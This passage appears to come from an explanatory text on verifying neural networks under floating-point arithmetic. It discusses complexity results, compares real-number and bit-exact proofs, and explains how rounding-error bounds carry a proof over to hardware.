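NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which the evidence and the time to check it may be exponentially long. The exact difficulty for general floating point is still unknown. Adding two numbers with different exponents requires shifting one of them first, and the shift may be too long for the method that gives the PSPACE result in the other cases.

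For a network whose weights are already in the machine's format, the evidence for a violation is an input. A checker can run the network on that input and inspect the output, even if the specification refers to bits. The complexity rises to PSPACE only when the specification is bit-level and the length of the number format is part of the problem. Verifying a finished 32-bit network against linear constraints therefore stays in the same complexity class as before. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound verifiers for quantised networks are feasible without any asymptotic overhead. This conclusion does not cover running times in practice, where the software verifiers are still far behind.

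### When a real-number proof is enough

Verifiers that assume real arithmetic can handle much larger networks. VGGNet16, used in VNN-COMP, has 138 million parameters, about 800 times as many as the largest network in the C benchmark. A proof over the real numbers also does not depend on a particular processor, library or compiler, whereas a bit-exact proof may no longer apply if a software update changes the order of additions.

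The evidence from normally trained networks also favours the real-number approach. Murray found no false certificates for them at normal distances. For the C benchmark, 208 VNN-COMP queries with known counterexamples were translated, and only two had to be discarded because no counterexample still worked in the C program. Neither result guarantees the same for other networks. Murray points out that the exact certifier is reliable for ordinary networks only because their rounding errors are tiny, and it never checks the size of those errors. It gave almost the same verdicts for the altered digit classifier, where the errors were a million times larger.

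A bound on the rounding error can extend a real-number proof to the floating-point network, with far less work than a bit-exact proof. If the network later moves from a processor to a graphics card with the same number format, the proof and the bound both remain valid, provided the new hardware still rounds each operation in the standard way. A move to 16-bit arithmetic requires a new bound. If that bound exceeds the proof's margin, the verifier has to prove the property again with a larger margin, which may not be possible.
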